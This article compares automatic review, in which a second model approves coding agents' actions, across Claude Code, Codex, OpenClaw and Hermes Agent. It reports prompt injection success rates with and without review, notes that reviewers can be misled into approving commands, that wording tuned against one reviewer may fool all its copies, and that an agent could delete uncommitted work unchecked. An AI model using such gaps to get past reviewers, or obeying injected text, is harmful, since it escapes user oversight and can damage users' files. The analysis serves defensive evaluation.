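Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded with automatic review on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with all approvals turned off. The models themselves were resisting nearly every attempt, so the test is weak evidence of how much automatic review helps.

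OpenAI's results in the same test are better evidence that review helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with automatic review. Codex also keeps its sandbox on during automatic review, so the sandbox may account for part of the drop. The attackers had tuned their text against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had since updated its reviewer.

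### Fewer interruptions, but no limit on a wrong approval

A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with no approvals at all, and almost any competent automatic reviewer would improve on that. In the tester study, automatic review's block rate stayed flat however long the session ran. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven, and only three of those ended with a question to the user.

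The main objection to automatic review is that the harm from a wrong approval has no upper limit. If the reviewer wrongly approves a command in Claude Code, the command runs with the user's file permissions unless the user has separately turned on a sandbox. In Codex, an approved request can go beyond the sandbox.

Attackers can also study an automatic reviewer more easily than they can study each user. People approve carelessly at different moments, but wording that tricks one copy of a reviewer may work against everyone who uses it. OpenAI found in its own tests that its reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving commands, and the company does not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. Codex does not send the reviewer actions that it already permits inside the sandbox, so the reviewer would not stop the agent from deleting a user's uncommitted work there.

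These objections justify keeping a sandbox alongside the reviewer, but they are weak reasons to prefer prompts, which don't limit the damage either. Prompts are preferable only when a mistake would do serious harm and somebody will read each request. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Which open-source projects use it

Claude Code and Codex both offered automatic review by the end of April. Wang and colleagues wrote in May that no product had adopted screening by risk, which was already out of date unless they meant something narrower than automatic review.

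OpenAI publishes the code and policy for Codex's automatic reviewer but leaves the feature off by default. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, May 2026) lists the user as the default reviewer. A release on 7 August added a command-line flag that turns automatic review on, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). In the desktop app, users have to add the option to a menu and then select it, according to OpenAI's documentation.

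OpenClaw's version is also opt-in, while Hermes Agent's narrower one is on by default. OpenHands' risk ratings apparently come from the agent's own model, so they aren't an independent review.

| Agent | What the second model reviews | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (commercial) | Most actions except reading and project edits | On in new interactive sessions |
| Codex | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some outside tools | Off |
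| OpenClaw | Commands not on the owner's allowlist | Off |
| Hermes Agent | Commands that match dangerous patterns | On |

The last column is a poor guide to which agent is safest. A new Codex user has a sandbox but no automatic reviewer. A new Hermes Agent user has an automatic reviewer for some commands, but nothing contains the commands it approves.
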